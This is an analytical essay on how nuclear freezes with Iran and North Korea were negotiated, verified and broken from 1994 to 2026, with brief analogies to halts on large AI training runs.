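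The Europeans tried again in Paris in November 2004, this time listing the activities Iran would suspend. According to the text in Iran Watch's *Agreement Between the Government of Iran and the Governments of France, Germany* (2004), these were the manufacture, import, assembly and testing of centrifuges, and all tests or production at any conversion plant. The suspension would last as long as negotiations on a long-term agreement proceeded. The Europeans acknowledged that it was voluntary and not a legal obligation.

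Iran kept converting uranium in the weeks before the suspension took effect on 22 November. In mid-October, inspectors had found no sign of finished gas at Isfahan. By the deadline, Iran had put all 37 tonnes of its yellowcake through the first stages of conversion and had turned part of the result into gas. The board of the IAEA (2004) noted with concern that production had continued up to the last day. Crail and Lorenzo Sobrado cite press reports that Iran rushed to turn 22 tons of uranium into gas. The reports seem to overstate how much Iran finished, but they seem right that it hurried. On the eve of the board's meeting, Iran also asked to exempt 20 centrifuges for research, then dropped the request after a weekend of negotiation.

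The Paris list worked for about eight months. Inspectors visited the pilot enrichment plant every month, sealed the process lines at Isfahan, and accounted for all but 1 per cent of the uranium that had gone through them. The remaining dispute was over construction. In May 2005 inspectors saw building work in the underground hall at Natanz that was meant to hold thousands of centrifuges. Iran described it as civil construction, which its undertaking did not cover, and the IAEA noted on later visits that the work was continuing.

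On 1 August 2005 Iran told the IAEA that it would restart the Isfahan plant. The agency asked it to leave the seals in place until inspectors had set up cameras and checked the material, to avoid a break in what the agency calls continuity of knowledge. Iran began feeding yellowcake into an unsealed part of the plant on 8 August and removed the other seals two days later, once the extra cameras were up. By the end of the month it had converted almost seven tonnes of uranium into gas. The Arms Control Association's *Iran Restarts Uranium Conversion* reported that the Europeans halted the negotiations. Iran began enrichment tests in February 2006, and on 13 April it declared that it had enriched uranium to 3.6 per cent. Dawn reported that inspectors' samples tended to confirm this.

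### Rouhani's account

Hassan Rouhani, Iran's lead negotiator, described his strategy to a council of senior officials in a speech that an Iranian journal printed in September 2005. He said Iran had agreed to suspend only those activities in which it had no technical problems. While diplomats talked in Tehran, he said, technicians installed equipment at Isfahan, and "by creating a calm environment, we were able to complete the work". He also expected the talks to delay a referral to the Security Council by about a year. Kane (2006), in *Nuclear Decision-Making in Iran*, quotes him as saying that Iran had about 150 centrifuges when the talks began and about 500 ready at the time of the speech. She concludes that Iran deliberately used the calm as a smokescreen.

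The date of the speech affects how much it proves. Iran Primer's *Rouhani in his own words* places it in mid-2005, while Kane puts it in October or November 2004. The fuller translation of Rouhani (2005), in *Beyond the Challenges Facing Iran and IAEA Concerning the Nuclear Dossier*, ends with him telling the council that it is time to break the fast. Ramadan fell in October and November in 2004, and in 2005 it began only after the speech had appeared in print, so Kane is almost certainly right. Rouhani was therefore describing the loose Tehran understanding of 2003, and his boast is weak evidence about the Paris agreement, which closed the gap at Isfahan shortly afterwards.

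Rouhani was also defending himself against critics at home who thought he had conceded too much, which gave him a reason to present every concession as harmless to the nuclear program. The technical record suggests that the suspension did set the program back, since Iran ran its first full cascade, a linked group of 164 centrifuges, only in March 2006. *Rouhani's Nuclear Views* (Clawson, 2013) cites a book Rouhani published in 2011, which says that the Supreme Leader, Ali Khamenei, regarded the Paris agreement as a mistake and let it go ahead only because Rouhani had gathered so much support for it. Khamenei would have had less reason to object if the agreement had been only a cover for advancing the program.

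Rouhani also complained in the speech that the Europeans had promised to get Iran's case off the IAEA board's agenda by June 2004 and had failed, partly because of American opposition and partly because work had started at Isfahan. Iran resumed making centrifuge parts in response. He said of the Europeans, "They think we are out to dupe them", and added that Iranians thought the same of them.

At Isfahan in 2003 and 2004, Iran finished the slow, expensive part of its programme, which the suspension had not clearly covered. It did not need to hide the work, and diplomacy protected it from sanctions in the meantime. A halt to large AI training runs would leave a similar gap if it let developers keep building data centres.

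### A freeze that held, 2013–15

Over the next eight years, talks were sporadic and produced no freeze. In 2006 the Security Council ordered Iran to stop enriching uranium and then imposed sanctions, but Iran continued. By late 2013 it had installed about 19,000 centrifuges and was enriching some uranium to nearly 20 per cent.

In June 2013, the month Rouhani won the presidency, Clawson predicted that Iran could probably get an agreement that left it with robust nuclear capabilities, provided it became more transparent and accepted modest limits. In November, Iran and six powers (the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China) agreed on the Joint Plan of Action, which would apply while they negotiated a final agreement. The interim agreement took effect on 20 January 2014.

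Under the plan, Iran stopped enriching above 5 per cent. It had about 209 kg of gas enriched to nearly 20 per cent, and within six months it diluted roughly half and converted the rest to oxide, a solid that cannot go back into a centrifuge without further processing. It installed no more centrifuges and halted the main work on a reactor at Arak that could have produced plutonium. Inspectors got daily access to the enrichment plants, and the IAEA reported every month on whether Iran was complying. In return, the six powers released a few billion dollars of Iran's frozen oil revenue in instalments and imposed no new nuclear sanctions.

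Iran was allowed to keep enriching uranium to 5 per cent and to continue its existing research, and its total stock of low-enriched uranium grew during the talks. The main dispute was over which research was allowed. In November 2014 inspectors reported that Iran had fed uranium gas into a newer type of centrifuge for the first time. Critics in Washington called this a violation. Iran stopped after American diplomats raised the issue, and the talks continued.

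Like the Paris suspension, the interim plan consisted of voluntary measures, so legal force does not explain why it did better. The plan limited Iran's stockpile as well as its enrichment, so Iran could not build up dangerous material before a deadline and keep it. It also limited what the other side could do. Because the money came in instalments, either side could stop delivering within weeks if the other did. Circumstances also helped, since sanctions had cut Iranian oil exports heavily and Iran had a new president who had campaigned on ending its isolation. A government less eager for a deal might have accepted the same text and tested its limits more.

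The two sides extended the plan twice and concluded the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA) in July 2015. American negotiators wanted the agreement to ensure that Iran would always need at least a year to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. Before the interim plan, the American government estimated that time at two to three months. To lengthen it to a year, the agreement let Iran enrich uranium with only about 5,000 centrifuges, all of the oldest type, capped enrichment at 3.67 per cent, and limited the stock of enriched uranium to 300 kg in gas form. Some of these limits were to lapse after ten to fifteen years.

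The one-year breakout time was meant to give inspectors time to notice a breakout and governments time to agree on a response. It covers only the time needed to make the material for a bomb. The estimate also holds only if Iran uses plants the inspectors know about, so the JCPOA put cameras and seals on the workshops where Iran made centrifuge parts.

### Sixty per cent during the Vienna talks

The United States left the JCPOA in May 2018 and restored its sanctions. Iran kept to the limits for another year. From the summer of 2019 it exceeded them in steps it announced beforehand and described as reversible. In a speech excerpted by Crisis Group, a conflict research organisation, Rouhani said that Washington "must lift all sanctions before any action is taken" if it really wanted to negotiate.

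In November 2020 assassins killed Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, the scientist whom Western governments regarded as the founder of Iran's former weapons programme. Iran blamed Israel. The Iranian parliament responded with a law that required the country to enrich uranium to 20 per cent and, unless sanctions ended, to cooperate less with inspectors. Iran did both early in 2021, before talks on reviving the JCPOA opened in Vienna on 6 April.

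Five days into the talks, an explosion cut the power at Natanz and damaged centrifuges. Iran again blamed Israel. Two days later it announced that it would enrich to 60 per cent for the first time, and it had begun by 17 April. Material at 60 per cent has almost no civilian use in Iran, and enriching to that level is most of the work of reaching weapons grade. Iran had 10 kg of it in August 2021 and 56 kg a year later, as the negotiations gradually ended without an agreement.

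No freeze applied during these talks, and Iran openly enriched uranium to 60 per cent. The JCPOA still formally capped enrichment at 3.67 per cent, but Iran argued that the text allowed it to stop performing its commitments once the United States had reimposed sanctions, so the limit no longer applied. The European governments rejected this argument and considered the enrichment a breach.

The damage to the inspectors' record lasted longer. In February 2021 Iran stopped giving the IAEA the extra access it had granted under the JCPOA. The cameras in the centrifuge workshops kept recording, but Iran withheld the recordings, promising to hand them over if sanctions ended. An attack on a workshop at Karaj in June 2021 destroyed one camera, and Iran blocked the agency from replacing the equipment there for about six months. In June 2022, after the agency's board censured Iran over uranium traces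 found at undeclared sites, Iran removed 27 cameras. The agency's head, Rafael Grossi, warned that within three or four weeks the agency would no longer be able to piece together what had happened.

An inspector who loses access for a month can still count the centrifuges in a known hall when he returns, but not the parts that workshops made and sent elsewhere in the meantime. Each gap therefore adds permanently to the uncertainty, even if later access is perfect, because nobody can fully establish the baseline for a new agreement. Iran, however, maintained in a note to the IAEA, published by the state news agency IRNA (2024), that it had fully complied with its safeguards agreement, the basic inspection treaty, and had done its utmost to help. Most of the monitoring Iran ended in 2021 did go beyond that treaty, so the IAEA could lose much of its record without Iran breaking its basic obligations.

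### Talks and attacks, 2025–26

Iran and the United States began a new round of talks in April 2025, with Oman as mediator. They did not agree on an interim freeze. Iran had sharply increased its production of uranium enriched to 60 per cent the previous December, after another censure by the IAEA's board, and its stock of that uranium grew from 275 kg in early February 2025 to 409 kg in mid-May.

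On 12 June the board found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations. The same day, Iran told the agency about a further enrichment plant at Isfahan, and inspectors planned to visit it on the 13th. Israel attacked that morning, two days before Iranian and American negotiators were due to hold a sixth round of talks. The United States joined the bombing on 22 June. The strikes destroyed or badly damaged Iran's other enrichment plants, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), but nobody has publicly accounted for the enriched uranium.

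Iran then shut inspectors out of the bombed sites. In September 2025 the UN restored its old sanctions through the JCPOA's snapback procedure. By December the IAEA was still asking for access to the sites and to Iran's stock of uranium enriched to 60 per cent (Ahmadi, 2025, *UN chief’s report unlikely to satisfy Iran*), while Iran cited its security after the war.

A second war began on 28 February 2026, when Israel and the United States attacked Tehran and other cities. The strikes killed Khamenei, and Iran fired missiles and drones in response and closed the Strait of Hormuz. A ceasefire followed on 8 April. In early June, Ynet's *US-Iran talks narrowed to four nuclear issues before attacks* (2026) reported that negotiators had only enrichment limits, the stockpile, the dismantling of key sites and snap inspections left to settle when new attacks put the talks in doubt.

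They survived, and on 18 June the two governments signed a memorandum. American officials who read the draft to journalists said that under one clause Iran would at minimum dilute its enriched uranium, while the United States would waive sanctions without permanently ending them, according to the Associated Press' *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war* (2026). The memorandum gave the two governments sixty days, until 17 August, to reach a final nuclear agreement. They did not reach one by then, according to Xinhua's *Tehran never leaves negotiating table, ready to engage in talks* (2026).

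Since then, both sides have alternated between interest and refusal. On 31 October Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, called a letter from Vice President JD Vance positive but saw no need to meet. On 9 November *US and Iran are quietly negotiating as Middle East remains on edge* (Salem, 2026) described Trump's clearest indication yet that diplomacy could avert another war. Three days later Trump said that the United States did not need a deal and told Vance to focus on domestic matters (Arms Control Association, *Trump Casts Doubt on Iran Talks*, 2026).

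The stockpile remains the main obstacle, according to Webindia123's *Iran-US negotiations stalled over uranium enrichment dispute, mediators warn of renewed conflict* (2026). The secretary of Iran's security council has repeated that the uranium will not leave the country, according to RFE/RL's *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country*. On 6 December Araghchi said that Iran had never left the negotiating table. He asked the Americans to either meet seven Iranian demands or take steps to build enough confidence to discuss them.

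### What inspectors have measured

The figures below come from IAEA reports, except the estimates of breakout time, which come from American officials. The weights for 2014 and 2016 are for uranium gas, and the later weights are for only the uranium in that gas.

| Date | Highest enrichment level | Stock at that level | Published breakout estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2014 | Nearly 20% | About 209 kg | Two to three months |
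| January 2016 | 3.67% | At most 300 kg | At least a year |
| February 2022 | 60% | 33 kg | A few weeks or less (April 2022) |
| February 2023 | 60% | 88 kg | About 12 days |
| August 2024 | 60% | 165 kg | One or two weeks (July 2024) |
| May 2025 | 60% | 409 kg | Probably less than one week |
| 13 June 2025 | 60% | 440.9 kg | None for that date |
| November 2026 | Unknown | Unverified | No verified basis for one |

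By 2023 the breakout estimate had become almost uninformative. Iran's stock of uranium enriched to 60 per cent nearly doubled between February 2023 and August 2024, but the estimate hardly changed, because it covers only the material for a first bomb. Additional stock mainly increases the number of bombs that could follow. Grossi has said that the stock of June 2025 could be enough for as many as ten bombs if Iran decided to build them, but stressed that this did not mean it had a weapon.

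News reports still put Iran's enriched uranium stock at 440.9 kg. EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026) reports that the IAEA's estimate dates from 13 June 2025 and that the agency cannot establish the stock's present size, composition or location. Under IAEA guidelines, inspectors should check such material every month. Since the war of June 2025, they have inspected only the Bushehr power station, most recently in September 2026, according to Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026).

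In its report of 13 November 2026, the agency said it does not know exactly where the Isfahan enrichment plant is or whether it contains nuclear material. It also noted regular vehicle traffic at the entrance to the Isfahan tunnels, where Iran is thought to keep its most highly enriched uranium. The Arms Control Association presumes the agency fears that Iran is moving part of the stock to the new plant. The traffic is weak evidence for that, since Iran might equally be clearing rubble or protecting the site against another attack, and no one outside Iran can tell which without access to the site.

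On 19 November the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*). The Arms Control Association agrees that Iran's refusal to let inspections resume violates its safeguards agreement, but it also calls the February attack illegal. Iran replies that it cannot discuss monitoring while the American president threatens to bomb the facilities. It has also complained to the IAEA about an American reward of up to $20 million for information on its programme, and asked for assurances that inspectors' findings will stay confidential. Iran has an obvious interest in hiding its uranium stock, but its worry about confidentiality has some basis, because an attacker could use an inspection report that located the uranium to target it.

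### Cover, retaliation or leverage

The best evidence that Iran used talks as cover comes from 2003 and 2004, when its own negotiator said that diplomacy had given Iran time to finish Isfahan. The rush before the Paris deadline fits his account. But cover is a weaker explanation of the whole record, because the programme also grew in years without serious talks. Iran installed most of its centrifuges between 2006 and 2013. Its stock of 60 per cent uranium grew by 46 kg in the year to August 2022, when the Vienna talks were mostly under way or paused, and by about 220 kg in the two and a half years after they failed. If Iran had relied on talks for cover, it should have slowed down when they ended. The talks in spring 2025 are harder to judge, because the stock grew faster than ever while they went on, but Iran had raised production four months before they opened.

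The order of events after 2018 supports Iran's claim that it was responding to others. It stayed within the JCPOA for a year after the American withdrawal. It moved to 60 per cent enrichment two days after the sabotage at Natanz, had the cameras removed after one censure, and made the December 2024 increase after another. Still, the timing shows only what prompted each step. Iran could have responded to the sabotage by enriching more uranium to a low level, but it chose a level with little use except as a threat or as preparation. Events after 2018 also cannot explain why it hid the programme until 2003.

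Iran also seems to have built up some capabilities to trade them. In 2014 it gave up its entire stock of gas enriched to nearly 20 per cent in exchange for limited relief from sanctions, and the memorandum of June 2026 would have had it dilute the 60 per cent stock. In his speech, Rouhani described a different aim, which was to complete the fuel cycle so that the world would have no choice but to accept it, as it had accepted Brazil's enrichment and Pakistan's bomb. A state with that aim would trade away its surplus material and keep the ability to make more. Iran did roughly this in 2015, and its refusal to send the uranium abroad is consistent with the same aim.

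These explanations are compatible, and different officials in Tehran probably held different ones. The idea that Iran used talks as cover fits the first talks best, and retaliation fits the steps from 2019 to 2021. The interim plan of 2013 is the best evidence that Iran advanced to gain leverage. It also shows that Iran would stop advancing during talks when the terms covered the right things and gave it something in return.

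Iran's opponents also acted during negotiations. Someone sabotaged Natanz during the Vienna talks, and in June 2025 Israel attacked two days before a scheduled meeting between Iran and the United States, which joined the attack nine days later. American sanctions continued throughout both rounds. Israel was not a party to either negotiation and had made no promise to wait. To Iran's leaders, though, the lesson would have been that a country can lose much of its programme while its diplomats are negotiating, and that restraint offers no protection. A freeze that covers only enrichment leaves the other parties free to use sanctions, sabotage and force. The 2013 interim plan held off new nuclear sanctions but contained no promise about attacks.

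The wars have also reduced the leverage Iran gets from its stock of enriched uranium. Other governments will make concessions for the removal of 440.9 kg only if inspectors can confirm that Iran has no more. If Iran agreed tomorrow to dilute its uranium, inspectors would first have to find out how much it has. They have had no record of the bombed sites for almost eighteen months, and their record of Iran's centrifuges has been incomplete since 2021.

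## Opening a second route: North Korea's frozen reactor and its other programmes

A state can make nuclear weapons from either plutonium or highly enriched uranium. Plutonium forms when uranium fuel absorbs neutrons in a reactor, and a chemical plant then separates it from the spent fuel, a step called reprocessing. By the early 1990s North Korea had both a reactor and a reprocessing plant at Yongbyon. It kept them idle under international supervision from 1994 to 2002, but during those years it secretly bought equipment for enriching uranium.

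### The freeze at Yongbyon

In 1992 North Korea told the IAEA that it had separated plutonium once, producing about 90 grams, but inspectors concluded that it had reprocessed fuel several times since 1989. North Korea refused to let them examine two suspicious sites and announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and for a time war seemed possible.

On 21 October 1994 North Korea and the United States settled the crisis with the Agreed Framework. Under the text, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *Agreed Framework*, North Korea had one month to freeze its reactors and related plants, but could put off dismantling them until it had two new power reactors. These would be light-water reactors, which American officials considered harder to use for weapons. The United States agreed to organise a consortium to build them by a target date of 2003, and to supply 500,000 tons of heavy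 fuel oil a year in the meantime.

According to GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (1998), a report by the auditors of the US Congress, the freeze covered five facilities: a small working reactor of 5 megawatts, the reprocessing plant, a fuel-rod plant, and two unfinished reactors of 50 and 200 megawatts. IAEA inspectors confirmed in late November 1994 that work at all five had stopped, and from then on some inspectors always stayed in the country. They relied on cameras and tamper-evident seals, and visited unsealed areas at no more than an hour's notice. More than 8,000 spent fuel rods lay in a pond at the small reactor. The Carnegie Endowment (2003) put their plutonium content at 25 to 30 kg, enough for five or six weapons.

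The IAEA was confident that the five facilities were idle, but complained that North Korea would not let it monitor the reprocessing plant's liquid waste tanks, which held evidence of past work there. With the inspectors' consent, North Korea also ran some of the plant's equipment briefly each month, telling them that it wanted to keep the machinery in working order in case the agreement collapsed.

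The agreement also let North Korea put off full inspections, including any search of the rest of the country, until a significant part of the new reactor project was complete. In late 2002 that point was still about three years away. For eight years, inspectors knew very little about what North Korea might be building outside the five facilities they knew well.

The Agreed Framework did not mention enrichment but forbade it indirectly. *North Korea Admits Secret Nuclear Weapons Program* (Kerr, 2002) explains that the agreement required North Korea to remain in the Non-Proliferation Treaty and carry out a 1992 declaration in which both Koreas renounced enrichment plants. A secret enrichment programme was therefore a covert advance, though no inspector had the job of looking for one. According to the Arms Control Association's *Deconstructed*, experts widely believe that a hidden centrifuge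 enrichment plant is harder to find than a plutonium programme.

A halt to only the largest AI training runs would also leave a second route open, through small experiments on better training methods.

### Late oil and late reactors

The American side also fell behind on its commitments. The consortium, known as KEDO, was short of money from the start. It did not finish the oil deliveries due by October 1997 until December. The Arms Control Association attributed the delay to KEDO's finances and North Korea's poor facilities for unloading the oil. At a U.S. Senate hearing in 1998, a senator said that KEDO was $47 million in debt and behind on its deliveries, and that North Korea had responded by starting maintenance work at the reprocessing plant. Congress also complained about reports, cited by Jones (1999) in *Nuclear Nonproliferation*, that North Korea was reselling some of the oil abroad.

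The reactors were much further behind. Workers poured the foundation of the first in August 2002, and nobody expected it to run before 2008. North Korea was partly to blame. The Agreed Framework barred KEDO from shipping the nuclear components until the IAEA had verified North Korea's stock of nuclear material. That would take three to five years even with full cooperation, and North Korea refused to let the agency begin, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Another KEDO delay*.

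American policy changed when George W. Bush became president in 2001. In March 2002 his administration refused to certify that North Korea was complying, though it waived the requirement so that KEDO could still receive its funding. A leaked Pentagon review listed North Korea among the countries against which the United States should be ready to use nuclear weapons, even though the Agreed Framework had promised formal assurances against that. In August 2002 Washington demanded immediate inspections that the agreement did not yet require.

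These grievances are real, but Bush's change of policy cannot explain why the enrichment programme began. American officials had some information about suspicious purchases by the end of the 1990s, and the CIA later dated the centrifuge effort to about 2000. The late oil deliveries and stalled reactor construction came early enough to have influenced the decision. North Korea may also have wanted a second route whatever the Americans did.

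### The confrontation of October 2002

Most of the American evidence concerned purchases. Robert Einhorn, a former State Department official, recalled in the Arms Control Association's *Doubts Rise on North Korea's Uranium-Enrichment Program* that the information from the late 1990s was sketchy. In July 2002 the United States learned that North Korea was buying far more centrifuge parts than before, and by September US intelligence agencies had concluded that North Korea meant to produce enriched uranium in large amounts. Pakistan's president later acknowledged that a smuggling network run by the Pakistani engineer Abdul Qadeer Khan had supplied North Korea with 12 to 20 complete centrifuges, along with designs and components.

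James Kelly, an assistant secretary of state, confronted North Korean officials with the accusation in Pyongyang in early October. He reported that First Vice Foreign Minister Kang Suk Ju had admitted to the programme. North Korea later denied this and said it had only claimed to be entitled to such weapons. It offered to address American concerns in return for a nonaggression treaty, but Washington insisted that North Korea dismantle the programme before any discussion.

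In November the CIA told Congress that North Korea was building a plant that could produce enough uranium for two or more weapons a year, perhaps by mid-decade. The estimate, posted by the Federation of American Scientists, was much more definite than the evidence of purchases. On 14 November the United States and its partners suspended the oil shipments.

North Korea then ended the freeze in less than three weeks. The sequence is in IAEA's *Implementation of Safeguards in the Democratic People’s Republic of Korea* (2002):

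- On 12 December North Korea announced that it was lifting the freeze and asked the IAEA to remove its seals and cameras.
- On 21 and 22 December it cut most of the seals at the small reactor and all those at the pond that held the 8,000 rods, and disabled the cameras.
- By 24 December it had done the same at the fuel plant and the reprocessing plant.
- On 27 December it told the inspectors to leave, and the last two were due to fly out on the 31st.

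The IAEA proposed talks on an orderly change to ordinary inspections. North Korea replied that the freeze was a matter between itself and the United States. In January 2003 it announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

North Korea broke out openly, and governments knew about each step within days. Kerr had reported in November that North Korea would need about six months to extract the plutonium from the rods, which gave governments about that long to respond. The monitoring had worked, but the United States was preparing to invade Iraq and would not negotiate under pressure, and neither it nor North Korea's neighbours wanted to risk a war in Korea. They had not agreed on a response beforehand, and that time passed without one.

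### Reprocessing, talks and a first test

North Korea told American officials in July 2003 that it had finished reprocessing the rods by the end of June. The Six-Party Talks, which brought together the two Koreas, the United States, China, Japan and Russia, opened in Beijing in late August. North Korea had therefore extracted the plutonium before the diplomats first met, while they were still arranging the meeting. No freeze applied during the talks. North Korea kept the small reactor running and announced in May 2005 that it had unloaded another 8,000 rods.

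In September 2005 North Korea promised in a joint statement to abandon all its nuclear weapons and existing nuclear programmes. That same month, the US Treasury accused a bank in Macau of laundering North Korean money, and the bank froze about $25 million of it. North Korea stayed away from the talks in protest. On 9 October 2006 it tested its first nuclear device, which used plutonium.

The test made Washington more willing to bargain. Under an agreement reached in February 2007, North Korea shut Yongbyon down again. In October it agreed to disable the main plants by the end of the year, which meant removing or damaging parts so that a restart would take many months. The United States led that work, paid for the first stage, and supplied fuel oil along with its partners.

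American officials were also becoming less sure of the accusation that had ended the first freeze. In early 2007 Joseph DeTrani, the senior US intelligence official for North Korea, told the Senate that the agencies had high confidence North Korea had bought equipment for a large programme. KPBS (2007) quotes him as putting their confidence that the programme still existed at "the mid-confidence level". As late as November, intelligence officials said they did not know where the programme was, according to the Congressional Research Service (2007).

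Selig Harrison, a journalist who had followed Korea for decades, had already argued in *Did North Korea Cheat* that the Bush administration had presented a worst case as established fact. He had a good case at the time, because the agencies could document purchases but not the plant the CIA had described, and some officials had based their policy on the assumption that the plant existed. The evidence of purchases was still enough to show that North Korea was probably breaking its commitments.

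### The dispute over verification

Disablement went fairly well until the summer of 2008, when the two sides disagreed about how to check North Korea's declaration of its nuclear activities. The United States wanted inspectors to take samples and visit undeclared sites. North Korea argued that the current phase of the agreement required neither. This argument had some merit, since Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice had acknowledged in June that the United States had brought verification forward from a later phase. The American position was also understandable, because the declaration dealt mainly with plutonium and nobody could check the amount without samples.

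North Korea stopped the work in August, when the United States delayed taking it off a list of state sponsors of terrorism. In September it had the seals removed from the reprocessing plant and barred inspectors from it, as PBS News Hour's *N. Korea Bars U.N. Inspectors From Nuclear Plant* (2008) reported. The United States took North Korea off the list in October, and the work resumed. North Korea then slowed the work, blaming late energy aid, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US ships heavy fuel to NKorea despite slowing of nuclear disarmament*. By mid-December the United States had delivered all 200,000 tons of oil it had promised for this phase. The talks broke down that month over verification, as the Congressional Research Service (2008) records, and the parties have never resumed them.

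In April 2009 North Korea launched a long-range rocket, which the UN Security Council condemned. North Korea responded by expelling the inspectors again, and it tested a second nuclear device in May. The IAEA has had no access to the country since.

### Two thousand centrifuges

North Korea first publicly admitted to an enrichment programme in June 2009. On 12 November 2010 it showed a new plant at Yongbyon to Siegfried Hecker, a former director of the Los Alamos laboratory, and two colleagues from Stanford University. *A Return Trip to North Korea's Yongbyon Nuclear Complex* (Hecker, 2010) places the plant at the fuel fabrication site, one of the five facilities that inspectors had once monitored. Hecker had expected a couple of dozen centrifuges, according to the Arms Control Association's *N. Korea Reveals Uranium-Enrichment Plant*, but he saw a hall with 2,000 of them and a modern control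 room.

His hosts said that construction had begun in April 2009, the month the inspectors left. If so, the plant does not confirm the CIA's 2002 claim that one was already under construction. But North Korea could hardly have built and filled such a hall in nineteen months without years of earlier work, so it must have continued its programme secretly elsewhere. The agencies had claimed too much in 2002, and by 2007 their doubts matched the evidence but left them unprepared for what Hecker found.

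The hosts said the plant was for making power reactor fuel. But according to Senate testimony by DeTrani (2013), American intelligence judged that this plant and others that North Korea had not disclosed were for making weapons material. North Korea now had two routes to a bomb, and a new agreement would have to cover both.

### The Leap Day understanding

The next attempt did cover enrichment, but only at Yongbyon. On 29 February 2012 North Korea and the United States issued separate statements. North Korea would halt nuclear tests, long-range missile launches and enrichment at Yongbyon, and would let IAEA inspectors return. The United States would provide 240,000 tons of food aid. In its statement, North Korea committed to its part only while productive talks continued.

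On 16 March North Korea announced that it would launch a satellite. A satellite launcher uses much of the same technology as a long-range missile, and UN resolutions already prohibited North Korea from launching anything with ballistic missile technology. American negotiators said they had warned that a satellite launch would end the deal. North Korea answered that a satellite was not a missile. Neither published statement of the deal mentioned satellites. The rocket broke up shortly after take-off on 13 April. The United States had already suspended the food aid, and inspectors never returned.

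The Americans probably did give the warning, since several of them described it consistently. But because it was oral, North Korea could still argue the point in public. The understanding failed over a word that the negotiators could have defined in a sentence, though a government that wanted to launch a rocket might have found another reason to do it.

### The test halt of 2018

In April 2018 Kim Jong Un declared an end to nuclear and intercontinental missile tests. The next month North Korea blew up tunnels at its nuclear test site in front of journalists but not inspectors. After meeting Kim in Singapore in June, President Trump suspended large military exercises with South Korea.

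North Korea kept producing weapons material, which Kim had not promised to stop. The IAEA reported continuing nuclear activity in August 2018 and, according to Good Morning America, warned that its knowledge of the programme was declining. At a second summit, in Hanoi in February 2019, Kim offered to dismantle Yongbyon in exchange for relief from most of the sanctions that mattered. Trump wanted the deal to include enrichment sites outside Yongbyon, and the two leaders left without an agreement. The Americans had learned to ask about the second route, but they offered less than North Korea wanted for the first and so obtained no limit on either.

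In May 2019 North Korea resumed testing short-range missiles, which its declared halt to nuclear and intercontinental missile tests had not covered. Kim said at the end of that year that he no longer felt bound by the halt. In October 2020 he displayed a new intercontinental missile, the Hwasong-17, which had been developed without a full flight test. North Korea resumed intercontinental missile tests in March 2022. The halt to nuclear tests has lasted, with the last known test in September 2017. By then North Korea had tested six devices and may have needed fissile material more than further tests.

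### Where the programmes stand in 2026

The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) publishes the most widely used estimates. In its latest survey, *World nuclear forces*, Kristensen and Korda (2026) estimate that North Korea had probably assembled around 60 warheads by January 2026 and had enough material for at least 90. They find no public evidence of a working warhead for an intercontinental missile. The assembled total is 30 more than in 2023, according to The Asia Business Daily's *President Lee*.

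| Date | Published estimate | Source of the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Before the 1994 freeze | Plutonium for one or possibly two weapons | CIA |
| January 2018 | 10–20 warheads | SIPRI |
| January 2023 | About 30 warheads | SIPRI |
| January 2025 | About 50 warheads; about 40 kg of plutonium; 330–1,860 kg of highly enriched uranium | SIPRI and independent experts |
| January 2026 | About 60 warheads; material for at least 90 | SIPRI |
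| June 2026 | Capacity to make about 375 kg of weapons-grade uranium a year | VERTIC |

The warhead figures are rough, and SIPRI has changed its method since 2018, so the table shows the direction of change better than its pace. North Korea moved most of its production to uranium, for which the estimate is the least certain. The upper end of that estimate is more than five times the lower end because outsiders do not know how many centrifuges North Korea has run or for how long. The plutonium estimate is tighter because satellite images can show when a reactor is operating.

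Enrichment has expanded quickly this year. On 3 June Kim visited a new plant, which analysts at VERTIC, a London group that studies verification, identified as a building at Yongbyon. Their capacity estimate, in International Panel on Fissile Materials' *New enrichment facility in North Korea* (2026), covers this plant and the older ones. In August the IAEA reported that the building could hold up to 28 centrifuge cascades, and that an annex at Kangson, a separate site near Pyongyang, seemed to have begun operating in January. The agency had to rely on satellite images and North Korean press photographs, according to The Korea Times' *North Korea builds new Yongbyon uranium enrichment facility, IAEA says* (2026).

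In November the agency's head, Grossi, reported that North Korea had also enlarged its older enrichment plant at Yongbyon (Zwirko (2026), in *UN watchdog voices ‘serious concern’ over upgrades at North Korean nuclear site*). Two weeks later satellite images showed another large building going up next to the main reactor (Zwirko (2026), in *North Korea starts large new construction project at Yongbyon nuclear complex*). The building's purpose is not yet clear. North Korea maintains that its status as a nuclear power is irreversible and that the IAEA has no right to interfere.

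### How much plutonium the freeze prevented

The CIA estimated in November 2002 that the small reactor could make about 6 kg of plutonium a year. At that rate, it could have made nearly 50 kg over the eight years of the freeze, more than the total stock that experts attribute to North Korea today. The freeze also kept North Korea from extracting the 25 to 30 kg in the spent rods until 2003.

The two unfinished reactors matter far more, but their likely output is much less certain. The CIA thought that together they could make about 275 kg of plutonium a year. In January 1995 the US defence secretary told Congress that, without the freeze, North Korea would have finished one that year and the other in 1996. Those dates were probably too early. North Korea told inspectors that it had made only half the graphite blocks for the first reactor and none for the second. The IAEA could not confirm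 this, but the country's collapsing economy would probably also have slowed construction. Still, if both reactors had run at full capacity for only the last two years of the freeze, they would have produced about 550 kg.

If the freeze pushed North Korea into enriching uranium, some of the uranium it has today should be counted against the freeze's benefits. The CIA thought in 2002 that an enrichment plant would give North Korea a substitute for the frozen plutonium, according to Nautilus Institute's *DPRK Briefing Book*. The freeze was probably not the main cause of the enrichment, because North Korea kept both routes going after the freeze ended. The substitute was also slow to arrive. Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Beyond the Agreed Framework* projected that North Korea might begin making uranium weapons between early 2004 and early 2006. The first enrichment plant that outsiders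 saw was new in late 2010, though an undisclosed one may have started earlier.

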